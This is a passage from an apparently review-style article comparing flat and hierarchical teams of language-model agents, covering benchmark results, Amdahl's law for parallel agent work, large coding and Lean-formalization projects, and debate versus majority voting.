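The hierarchy won by wide margins on MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0 but lost to the flat team on MuSR with two of the three models. It used 46% to 79% fewer tokens in every case, largely because it left some agents out. On an average SQuAD question with GPT-OSS-120B, seven agents in a shared discussion used about 13,000 tokens, the hierarchy about 3,300, and a single agent 425. The budgets were therefore unequal, but the hierarchy had the smaller one, so the difference can't explain why it won.

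Muralidharan and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. In their flat teams, three, five or seven agents answer a multiple-choice question separately, read one another's answers, revise over two to four rounds and then take a majority vote. Their hierarchical teams have either a leader and three subordinates or a leader, two managers and four subordinates. The leader first gives each member different instructions, such as looking for counterexamples, and later chooses the team's final answer, even if the majority disagrees.

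The four tasks test common sense (CommonsenseQA), multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA), social understanding (Social IQa) and recognition of veiled hate speech (Implicit Hate). Accuracy is given in percent, again with the flat team's result first.

| Task | DeepSeek | LLaMA | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 66 / 50 | 79 / 69 | 71 / 64 | 85 / 75 |
| StrategyQA | 61 / 55 | 67 / 51 | 63 / 57 | 61 / 52 |
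| Social IQa | 49 / 42 | 54 / 44 | 52 / 45 | 68 / 54 |
| Implicit Hate | 38 / 32 | 44 / 39 | 36 / 41 | 49 / 42 |

Flat teams are ahead in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by an average of 8.2 points, but Muralidharan and colleagues give the average gain as 5.26 points. Their results for individual tasks don't match the scores either. On Social IQa, the flat team leads by 7 to 14 points with every model, but Muralidharan and colleagues report an average difference of 0.89 points and no significant effect. On Implicit Hate, flat teams lead by about 3 points on average in the scores, but hierarchies lead by 1.4 points in the statistical test. For StrategyQA, the same test statistic is given as both 4.36 and 5.13. The numbers may come from different sets of runs. Flat teams lead on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA in both the scores and the reported analysis, but the size of the lead is uncertain. On the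 other two tasks, there may be little or no lead.

The second layer of management may account for much of the difference. In a separate comparison, the team with one leader and three subordinates beat the team with managers by about 22 points on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, 20 on Social IQa and 8 on Implicit Hate. Muralidharan and colleagues don't say whether the hierarchical scores above combine the two designs. If they are an equal mix, the one-layer team would have averaged about 75%, 65%, 56% and 42% on the four tasks, compared with 75%, 63%, 56% and 42% for the flat teams. In that case, having a single leader didn't lower scores, and the managers caused the entire loss.

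### Why the results differ

The experiments changed several things along with the chain of command.

| | How the flat team decides | How the hierarchy decides | What workers in the hierarchy see | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Debate, then a vote | The orchestrator combines reports | Their own part of the task | Long tasks with tools |
| Wang and colleagues | One agent writes the answer within the discussion | One agent writes the answer in a separate last stage | The plan and the current draft | Questions about a text |
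| Muralidharan and colleagues | Majority vote | The leader chooses | The question and their own instructions | Short multiple-choice questions |

A majority vote can improve accuracy without any discussion. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller for them. A leader that always follows the majority gets the same benefit, and overruling the majority helps only if the leader's judgement is better. The leaders in the experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues ran on the same small models as their subordinates, so there was little reason to expect their judgement to be better than the majority's.

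Members of the flat teams could read one another's answers, but subordinates in the hierarchical teams could not. After the first round, the leader also had to keep each instruction under ten words. This hierarchy therefore fails the second condition for deliberation, that agents see one another's reasons. A fairer test of authority would add two teams, one whose subordinates read each other's answers before the leader decides and one whose members work in isolation and then vote. Comparing all four types of team would separate the effect of the leader from that of the discussion.

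The form of the answer probably mattered a great deal in the company experiment. Wang and colleagues scored SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer and penalises extra words. If the reference is "1066" and a team answers "Norman forces won that battle in October 1066", the date is right but the answer scores only 0.22 out of 1. A final stage that trims the answer to the required form can raise this score without improving the reasoning.

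That stage also seems to have made the hierarchy decline questions more often. On SQuAD questions with no answer in the passage, the single agent never declined, the flat team declined at most 3% of the time, and the hierarchy declined between 14% and 40% of the time, depending on the model and the settings. The published percentages fit a sample of 200 questions, 93 of them unanswerable. If that was the sample, a program that declined every question would score 46.5, well above all three flat teams. In that case, about 17 of the 32 points that GPT-OSS-120B gained from the hierarchy would come from declining correctly, and the rest from answers closer to the reference wording.

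Declining when the passage holds no answer is useful, and these gains are real, but they don't need a chain of command. A flat team could discuss the question and then pass the result to an agent whose only job is to decide whether there is an answer and to write it briefly. Wang and colleagues did not test this arrangement. The hierarchy lost most of its advantage on MuSR, a multiple-choice test that gives no credit for declining, and Wang and colleagues found limited gains on other multiple-choice tests too. The single-agent scores on MuSR are suspiciously low. Llama scored 10%, worse than random guessing, and many of its answers may have been marked wrong only because of their format.

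How much agents read also differs. In the flat company team, every agent reads the whole discussion, even when the question is simple. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) argues that this unlimited reading caused the poor returns that Kim and colleagues and others saw as teams grew. In its own design, agents have no leader or assigned jobs, and they publish findings to a shared store where others can pick them up. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, performance kept improving up to 128 agents. A flat team therefore doesn't need every agent to read everything, and some of the problems that researchers attribute to flatness may come from this unlimited reading.

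Task type also explains part of the disagreement. A leader has useful work to do when a task has separable parts, as on Finance Agent. Muralidharan and colleagues tested teams on multiple-choice questions about common sense, which have no parts to hand out, so the leader had to invent roles for its subordinates. They suggest that a hierarchy might do better on complex tasks with clear subtasks. In coding tasks, agents that edit the same files can also break each other's work.

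The effect of model strength is harder to assess. The smallest models did badly under a leader in one experiment, but in the other, Llama 3.1 8B more than doubled its MuSiQue score under the hierarchy, though results varied widely between runs. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three companies, strong workers under a weak orchestrator scored higher than weak workers under a strong orchestrator, by 2 points for OpenAI's models and 5 for Google's and Anthropic's. These gaps are small for a test of 100 questions, but they agree with the earlier finding on translation debates, where upgrading the debaters helped more than upgrading the judge. If this pattern holds, a hierarchy of weak agents would gain less from a stronger leader than from stronger workers.

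### The same model with the same information

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that most comparisons let agents' access to information vary along with the structure, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of the two. They tested five structures using the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools, basic prompt and limit on the length of each reply. They let the total cost vary because they consider it a property of the structure.

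The agents forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All the events took place after the model's training data ended, and the agents could see the market's price history but could not search the web. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

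| Structure | How it reaches a forecast | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential pipeline | Research, analysis and forecast in fixed order | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent ensemble | Three agents answer alone; the average counts | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator and specialists | A planner assigns parts and combines the results | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | Agents criticise each other and revise | 0.170 | $0.23 |
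| Forced consensus | Agents revise until they nearly agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The market price alone scored 0.152, so no structure improved on it. None of the differences between structures was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the 94 questions that every structure answered successfully, the orchestrator and the independent ensemble differed by 0.0002, while the orchestrator cost about three times as much. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take more than a million questions to confirm a difference that small, and roughly 2,000 to 2,500 to confirm a difference between the orchestrator and the debate.

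They had predicted that an orchestrator would produce well-calibrated forecasts, meaning that events it rated at 70% would happen about 70% of the time. Its calibration was among the worst of the five. The clearest signal is that forced consensus did worst, but confirming even that would take about 400 to 500 questions.

Discussion can go wrong, as it did on a question about whether the oil price would reach a certain level in April. The price did reach that level. The market had put the chance at 59%, the independent ensemble at 58% and the orchestrator at 55%, while the debate ended at 12% and the forced consensus at 15%. A single question proves little, but this was one of the three on which the structures disagreed most.

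Of these comparisons, this one best controls information, but its task left little room for any structure to help. Every agent could see the market price, which already reflects what many traders know, and without web search an orchestrator had no separate sources to assign. The near-tie between the orchestrator and the ensemble may therefore not hold for research tasks like the merger report.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compared 43 pairs of flat and hierarchical teams on writing reports from product reviews. The hierarchy could send work back for revision. Most reports scored too high to leave much room for a difference. For structure, 84% of reports from flat teams and 88% of those from hierarchies scored at least 4.5. In 11 pairs, the hierarchy sent nothing back, yet its reports still scored slightly higher on all three quality measures. That lead can't have come from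 revisions the hierarchy ordered. It may have come from how the hierarchy set up the work at the start, or from chance, as 11 pairs are too few to tell.

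## Who should divide the work when many agents build one thing?

When several agents write one program or one long proof, their parts have to fit together. One agent's function may call another's, and two agents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work. The team needs a way to decide who does what, and in which order. A leader can assign the tasks, a person or a program can assign them before the agents start, or each agent can pick its own. A controlled experiment found a clear advantage for assigning tasks in advance, but accounts of much larger projects are more mixed. At one company, a team with planners succeeded where equal agents had failed, but another team of equal agents wrote a working compiler.

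### How much of the work can run in parallel

Some steps have to wait for others, however well the work is divided. Gene Amdahl described this effect for computers in 1967, and *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to agents. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes, including 10 minutes of steps that must happen one after another. Five agents can share the other 90 minutes of work and finish it in 18. The whole job then takes 28 minutes, so the team is about 3.6 times as fast as one agent.

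In general, if a share p of the work can run in parallel and the team has s agents, the speedup is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that can run in parallel | Speedup with five agents | Limit with any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |

By Amdahl's law, if half the work must be done in sequence, a thousand agents are only about 20% faster than five. The law leaves out the time agents spend on messages, waiting and repairing conflicts, so a real team will usually do worse.

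### Twenty small functions

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents three small programming projects: a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data and a program for drawing vector graphics. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each project had twenty subtasks, each with its own tests. A subtask was to write one function in a separate file.

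Some functions depended on others. In the mathematics library, for example, the variance function uses the mean function, which uses the sum function. The researchers made three versions of every project, with a chain of two dependent subtasks in the highly parallel version, ten in the mixed version and sixteen in the highly serial one. The remaining subtasks were independent.

In the first experiment, each agent received a list of its own subtasks before the run. In the second, the agents chose subtasks from a shared list that showed the status and owner of each one, and they could message each other. Teams with assigned subtasks had a median speedup of 1.36. Teams that chose their own had a median speedup of 0.88, so the typical one was slower than a single agent.

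That second figure probably makes the teams that chose for themselves look better than they were. Some of their runs ran out of rounds, which never happened to teams with assigned tasks. The researchers had to repeat runs 91 times for this reason, and they left out runs that still failed after two repeats.

Even with assigned tasks, most teams fell short of the speedup predicted by Amdahl's law. On the highly parallel projects, teams of all sizes were typically 2.19 times as fast as one agent, and only the Claude teams came close to the prediction. The law also understates the speedup that was possible here. It assumes that no parallel work happens while the serial part is running, but one agent could work through the chain while the others wrote independent functions. If all twenty subtasks take equally long, five agents can finish the mixed version in the time one agent needs for ten subtasks.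 That is a speedup of 2, compared with the law's 1.7. For the highly parallel version, the limit is 5, compared with 3.6. The teams were therefore further from a perfect division of work than the comparison with Amdahl's law suggests.

### What went wrong when agents chose for themselves

Mieczkowski and colleagues counted three kinds of conflict in the teams that chose their own tasks: two or more agents writing to the same file at once, an agent replacing a file that a teammate had finished in an earlier round, and an agent starting on a function before the functions it depended on existed.

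In the first round of one run of the drawing project, three Gemini agents all claimed the first subtask, a function that formats numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. They collided partly because all the agents in a round acted at the same moment on the same list, so none could see what the others were about to pick. Copies of one model are also likely to pick the same item from the same list. Agents that choose in turn might collide far less often.

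The count of simultaneous writes may also overstate the damage, because it may include attempts that were blocked. Mieczkowski and colleagues describe agents silently overwriting each other's work, but their software blocked an agent from accessing a file that another agent was using.

The conflicts did show up as failed tests, with a median of 19 failures when agents chose their own tasks and 4 when tasks were assigned. These failures happened while the work was still going on. The system accepted an agent's report that a subtask was done without checking that its tests passed, so the experiment is better evidence about speed and wasted effort than about the quality of the finished code.

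Teams that chose their own tasks also sent more messages than assigned teams and had more rounds in which an agent communicated but finished nothing. Their token use grew with team size, but their speed did not. Assigned teams wasted effort too, especially when the work was mostly serial. On those projects, they used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and were 1.13 times as fast. In one Gemini run, 45% of the replies achieved nothing. One agent had all the remaining subtasks, and a teammate with nothing to do kept offering help and congratulations.

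### The cost of a slow member

Fixed assignments did worse on one measure, the lag of the slowest agent. If an agent is slow and no other agent may do its tasks, the whole team waits. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much longer the slowest agent took in each round than the average agent. The median gap was 2.64 seconds with assigned tasks and 1.42 seconds when agents chose their own. Among teams with assigned tasks, the median gap was 3.91 seconds on the mixed projects and 1.73 on the highly parallel ones, as one might expect when a single agent is responsible for a chain of tasks that others depend on.

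The researchers attribute the smaller gap in teams that chose their own work to flexibility, since a fast agent can pick up work that a slow one has not reached. These teams were still not faster overall, because the gap measures only the wait within a round and they had more unproductive rounds.

Designers of large computer systems get some of both benefits by assigning the work at the start, then giving a late task to a second machine as well and accepting whichever copy finishes first. A team of agents could do the same. This would help when an agent stalls, but it can't shorten a chain in which each step depends on the one before. The idle Gemini agent was watching a teammate work through such a chain, so it would have been little use even with permission to join in.

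### Where the plan came from

No agent in the experiment was in charge of any other, although the results seem to favor hierarchy. An ordinary computer program sorted the tasks by their dependencies, assigned each chain of dependent tasks to one agent and distributed the rest in turn. The researchers had already done the harder part of the planning by dividing each project into twenty functions, specifying exactly what each had to do and listing which ones depended on which. They also told the agents not to divide the subtasks any further.

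The experiment therefore compares a reliable plan with no plan. A live leader would have to work out the pieces and their dependencies, and could get them wrong. If it did not notice that the variance function depends on the mean function, it might assign the two to different agents at the same time. The agent writing the variance would then wait or write its own version of the mean, and the team would have the conflicts that the assigned teams avoided. A live leader could also do better than the program, by moving work away from a slow agent or changing a division that turned out badly.

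Kim and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that model-made plans lose much of the advantage. Their orchestrators were models that made their own plans, and the centralized teams had no clear lead over the decentralized ones on either software benchmark. However, the samples were small, and the tasks were much less neatly divided than twenty separate functions. Training an orchestrator specifically to divide work might narrow the difference between a live leader and a reliable plan.

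Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives one reason why clear assignments help. Models have had a lot of practice with tools, which take a defined input and return a defined output. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, and they struggle with long-lived peers when there is no clear hierarchy between them. A function with an exact specification gives an agent that kind of defined job, but so does a good task list written by a person. This explanation therefore supports clear tasks more than leaders.

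### Cursor's change from equal agents to planners

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried both arrangements on the same kind of work. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how its developers began with agents of equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. The developers used a lock, which lets only one agent at a time change the file, to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

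Agents held the locks too long, forgot to release them, crashed while holding them, or changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, because most of them were waiting. By Amdahl's law, this is the expected speed if between 30% and 47% of the work had to happen one agent at a time. Little of the programming itself had to be done that way, but the method of claiming tasks forced agents to wait for each other.

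The developers then removed the locks. Any agent could read the file freely, and its attempt to change the file failed only if another agent had changed it in the meantime. This was simpler and more robust, but according to Lin, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem from beginning to end. The work went on for long periods without progress.

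The next design divided the agents into planners, workers and a judge. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and they could start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers took a task, finished it and added their changes to the project without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, the judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems. In January 2026, such a team worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Hundreds of workers changed the same version of the project with few conflicts.

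The final design was less hierarchical than a company with the same job titles would be. The developers had also created an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts, but they dropped it because it caused more bottlenecks than it solved. Workers could resolve conflicts between their changes themselves. The design therefore kept central planning but mostly dropped central checking of the code. Feedback to the planners was also weak. One future improvement Lin lists is restarting planners when their tasks are complete so that they can plan the next step.

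The quality of the browser is harder to judge than its size. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). In another project, Cursor's agents replaced the framework behind the company's own interface, changing hundreds of thousands of lines over more than three weeks. The result passed early checks, but Lin says it still needed careful review.

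This is better evidence for planners than a single success, since the same developers had already tried equal agents and failed. But the structure was not the only possible cause of the improvement. Lin says that the prompts matter more than the surrounding software or the models, and that getting agents to coordinate took extensive experimentation with prompts. If the prompts improved between the first design and the last, some of the gain came from them. The developers also found some models much better than others at long projects. Nobody retested the equal agents using what the developers had learned.

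### A compiler without an orchestrator

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which Carlini had sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents work without a leader to write a compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions for a processor. The agents wrote 100,000 lines over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

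Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by creating a text file named after the task in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software accepted the first claim, and the second agent had to choose again. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted the file. The agents could otherwise communicate only through the notes and progress files they kept in the project. They usually just took the next most obvious problem.

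This resembles the design that failed at Cursor. One likely reason it worked here is that Carlini's agents had a separate lock for each task, while Cursor's shared one coordination file. An agent that held a lock too long blocked only its own task. The compiler project also had a better supply of ready-made tasks, because there were large test suites for C compilers. As long as hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. The agents could use the tests to see what remained to be done and check whether they had done it, two jobs an orchestrator would otherwise have.

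The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was a single huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one. A leader could have stopped the overwriting, but with only one visible bug to assign, it would have had no work for the other fifteen agents.

Carlini solved the problem by changing the test. A new program compiled a random selection of the Linux files with the agents' compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC, an established compiler. If the result worked, the bug was not in that selection, and if it failed, an agent could narrow the search by compiling more of the files with GCC. Different agents now found different bugs in different files, so they could work in parallel again, which raised the share p in Amdahl's law. It mattered less who assigned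 the tasks than whether anyone could find separate tasks to assign.

Carlini himself did some of a leader's work. He designed the tests and gave certain agents standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, improving the compiler's speed, criticising the overall design and writing documentation. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting changes that broke existing code. The compiler still had weaknesses. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC with all optimisations switched off, and it relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. A leader that kept the whole design in view might have prevented some of these problems, though Carlini's own explanation is that the project had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do.

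### Proofs with dozens and with a thousand agents

Computer-checked mathematics also suits large teams. Mathematicians can formalize a proof by writing it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A long proof breaks into many smaller statements, and agents can rely on each one as soon as Lean accepts its proof.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers for any n above 2. A researcher and dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the work contained 29,500 intermediate theorems.

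*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes early attempts that failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They recovered after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built for this kind of work. It keeps the plan in a shared graph that records how each statement breaks down into smaller ones. Any agent could divide a statement further or look up which unproved pieces it could start on. Each statement had its own file, so agents did not have to edit the same one. The researcher gave direction, but the agents did much of the dividing themselves.

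In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering the work. The only structure the designers gave the team was a hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers. They told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and they told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it about anything unclear. The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as in September, with at least ten times as many agents. It used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as in September, and its proof was a seventh as long.

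All the agents shared a database, which they used to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. They submitted proofs to a common store of files, where an automatic grader checked them. This reduced the communication the lead had to handle. If every helper had sent it one report of 1,500 tokens, it would have had about 1.5 million tokens to read. The team had a chain of command for assigning work, but any helper could use another's results without going through the lead.

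The lead also started with a good part of the plan. Martin describes a list of 60 statements, made up of the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it, and a one-sentence sketch of the route. The agents also had the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results that the September team had already proved. But with 999 helpers, there were almost 17 for each statement, so the agents had to split the milestones further without a human doing it for them.

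At the company Axiom Math, people supplied more of the direction. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups and whose proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. They gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have made public in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

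Even that blueprint was not fully reliable, because the published mathematics behind it contained errors. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most serious was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the published argument was flawed and the team had to find a different one. About a hundred mathematicians had worked out the full original proof over decades, with far more care than an orchestrator puts into a plan. The errors came to light because Lean rejects any step that does not follow, no matter who planned it.

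| Project | Who planned | How agents could communicate | Who or what checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, first design | Each agent, for itself | Through a shared file | No separate checker |
| Cursor, later design | Planners and sub-planners | Planners set tasks; workers did not coordinate with each other | A judge, at the end of each cycle |
| C compiler | Each agent, with tests and some roles from Carlini | Through task files, notes and the code | Automatic tests |
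| Fermat, September | A researcher, and any agent that split a statement | Through the shared graph | Lean |
| Fermat, November | The designers' 60 statements, then the lead | Helpers with the lead, and everyone through the database | Lean and an automatic grader |

Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent sends others out to search, has a simpler problem than any of these. Its workers gather information rather than build on shared files, so they can duplicate a search but can't break one another's code.

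### What a success without a comparison team can show

Each of these successes shows that an arrangement can work with a particular model, task, budget and set of checks. The compiler shows that a team of agents can build a large program without an orchestrator, and the thousand-agent proof shows that a large team can work under a single lead. Neither result shows whether the other arrangement would have been faster or cheaper, or would have produced something better.

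The two Fermat runs come closest to a comparison, but too much changed between them. The second team had a newer model, many more agents, better equipment, and the list of milestones and results from the first proof. Anthropic's designers had first put the whole team on one machine, and more than half of their runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Someone who knew only how those runs ended might have blamed the chain of command.

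Companies also have good reason to describe the projects that worked and leave out the others. Cursor's and Carlini's accounts are unusually useful because they include failures. If a failure disappears after one specific change, as the Linux deadlock did when Carlini changed the test, that is some evidence of its cause, even without a second team to compare against.

Most of these projects also had an automatic check, either Lean or a test suite, so the leader, if there was one, did not have to judge whether a piece of work was right. Many tasks lack such a check. In the merger example, no program can certify that a worker has read the filings correctly, so an orchestrator has to assess the reports as well as assign them. A method of dividing work that succeeds with automatic checks may do much worse without them.

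Some developers do report comparisons, though not between a leader and a team of equals. Cursor later released a product in which several agents check each other's work against a plan. Cursor reports in *Introducing Long-running Agents* that, in tests, people accepted the product's changes into their projects about as often as those of other agents, even though its changes were substantially larger. The plan, the mutual checks or the longer running time could explain this result.

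FormaTheoria, a system from researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick, has formalized four theorems from the same classification of groups. It runs independent tasks in parallel but makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. According to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), this was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallelism, though the comparison doesn't show who should divide the work. By Amdahl's law, at least 76% of the work must have run in parallel. The proof itself would have allowed a much larger speedup. One of the four theorems rests on a network of 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of dependencies in it has 458 levels. If every statement took equally long, a perfectly organised team could be up to 66 times as fast as one agent.

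An experimenter could test who should divide the work by giving two teams of the same size the same 60 statements, model and database. In one team, a lead agent would split and assign the work. In the other, any agent could split a statement or claim a piece that was ready, as on Prove2Me. A third team would follow a complete division written by people, to show how much a lead agent's bad planning hurts the results. Each arrangement would need several runs because results can vary by chance. A run on Fermat's Last Theorem takes about two billion output tokens, so a shorter theorem would be more practical.

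## What do agents gain and lose by discussing as equals?

When a question has no automatic check like those for the compiler and the formal proofs, a team of equals has to settle its disagreements by discussion, a vote, or both. Discussion lets agents correct each other's mistakes and share facts that only one of them has, but it can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. When all the agents have the same information, a simple vote often does as well as a debate. Discussion can help more when agents know different things, but teams of equals often fail to share what only some members know. They also tend to dilute their best member's views.

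### How a debate runs

In the debates that Du and colleagues introduced, copies of one model answer separately, then spend one or more rounds reading each other's answers and reasoning and revising their own. If they still disagree at the end, the team takes a majority vote.

In one example, two agents had to find the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed the number of rubies and answered 225. The other worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and correctly answered 595. After reading this, the first agent corrected its number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong, and answered 560. After another exchange, it agreed on 595. A vote on the first answers would have been a tie, but reading the other agent's reasoning led the first agent to the correct total.

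Du and colleagues had three copies of a ChatGPT model debate for two rounds. On arithmetic, debate scored 81.8%, a majority vote 69.0% and a single agent 67.0%. On school mathematics, debate scored 85.0%, a majority vote 81.0% and a single agent 77.0%, but debate's lead over voting was only about one standard error. Debate also used at least twice as many calls as the vote, because every agent answered at least twice. However, in some debates all the agents started with wrong answers and still reached the right one. A vote on the first answers could not have done that because, as *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) points out, even a weighted vote can only return an answer that some member gave.

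### How much of the gain comes from voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of having several answers from the effect of discussing them. They tested teams of five agents on seven benchmarks, with each team running on one of two small open models. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
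| Vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Voting outperformed debate with both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. Voting also took less computation, since it used only the agents' first answers.

Most of voting's lead over debate comes from the two mathematics benchmarks. On simple arithmetic, the Qwen agents scored 99% by voting and 76% after two rounds of debate. Debate made little difference on average across the other five benchmarks, where two rounds scored 1.3 points higher than voting with Qwen and 1.4 points lower with Llama. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debates also scored almost the same on the two benchmarks that Choi and colleagues tried.

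The arithmetic result is the opposite of what Du and colleagues found on the same kind of task. The models were different, and a vote of five is more likely to outweigh a random slip than a vote of three. Such differences can evidently affect whether debate beats voting.

### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of an agent's beliefs. The agent gives each possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

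Suppose there are two possible answers, and five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one, which gives each agent a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five agents answer correctly. If an agent then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching weight for each, its weights become 6 and 4, and its chance of being right is still 60%. Five correct answers would raise that chance to 80%, and a single correct answer would lower it to 40%, but the average over all possible rounds stays at 60%.

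The same holds for any starting weights. If the right answer has weight a, the wrong one has weight b, and there are N agents, the expected chance of being right after a round is

(a + N × a/(a + b)) / (a + b + N) = a/(a + b)

which is what it was before. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

In this model, discussion can make the final vote slightly less accurate. A vote on the five agents' first answers is right 68% of the time. If the agents exchange answers once before voting, the vote is right 67% of the time, although each agent is still right 60% of the time on average. After reading the same answers, the agents are more likely to be right or wrong together, and a vote works best when mistakes are independent.

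The argument's two main assumptions are that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them, and that each agent starts out about as likely to be right as the agents it reads, as copies of one model would be. The proof therefore allows for useful debates, but only if something in them favours correct answers over wrong ones.

Choi and colleagues showed this by locking an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. This raised the Qwen team's average after five rounds from 71% to 83%. A real team can't use this method because it requires an answer key, so the researchers also tried having agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. That raised the average from 71% to 75%, still slightly below a plain vote.

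Other researchers have looked for a signal that agents could use. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that accuracy should rise during a debate if agents state their confidence and are more confident when they are correct. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training agents to critique what they read can have the same effect.

### When agents can recognise a correct argument

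Debate can improve most on a vote when a minority of agents has the right answer and the others can recognise it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the effect of debate into gains and losses. Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right, and at least one agent has the right answer on 15 of the others. If debate corrects 6 of those 15 and one question that no agent had right at the start, but turns 4 of the 70 right answers wrong, the team gains three questions overall.

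Some models seem to benefit more from debate than others. With Qwen2.5-3B, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy did not rise during debate, much as the martingale argument predicts. With the newer Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% across eight tests, compared with 71.6% for a vote on twenty independent answers at a matched budget. But about three quarters of that gain came from one set of 60 questions on moral judgement, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. The average gain on the other seven tests was 0.8 points.

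*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents to independent agents that used the same number of tokens. On six benchmarks where every agent could see the whole question, teams that debated, shared a message board or had a coordinator delegate subtasks never beat a vote among the independent agents. This is probably because each agent already had all the evidence, so messages mostly repeated what their readers knew.

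### Facts that only one agent holds

Discussion should matter more when no agent knows enough to solve the problem alone. In 1985, the social psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced a way to test this in human groups, called a hidden profile. As *Consilience* (2026) describes it, all members receive the same facts pointing to a wrong choice, and each also has private facts that together point to the right one. A later meta-analysis found that human groups spent much more time on the shared facts than on the private ones.

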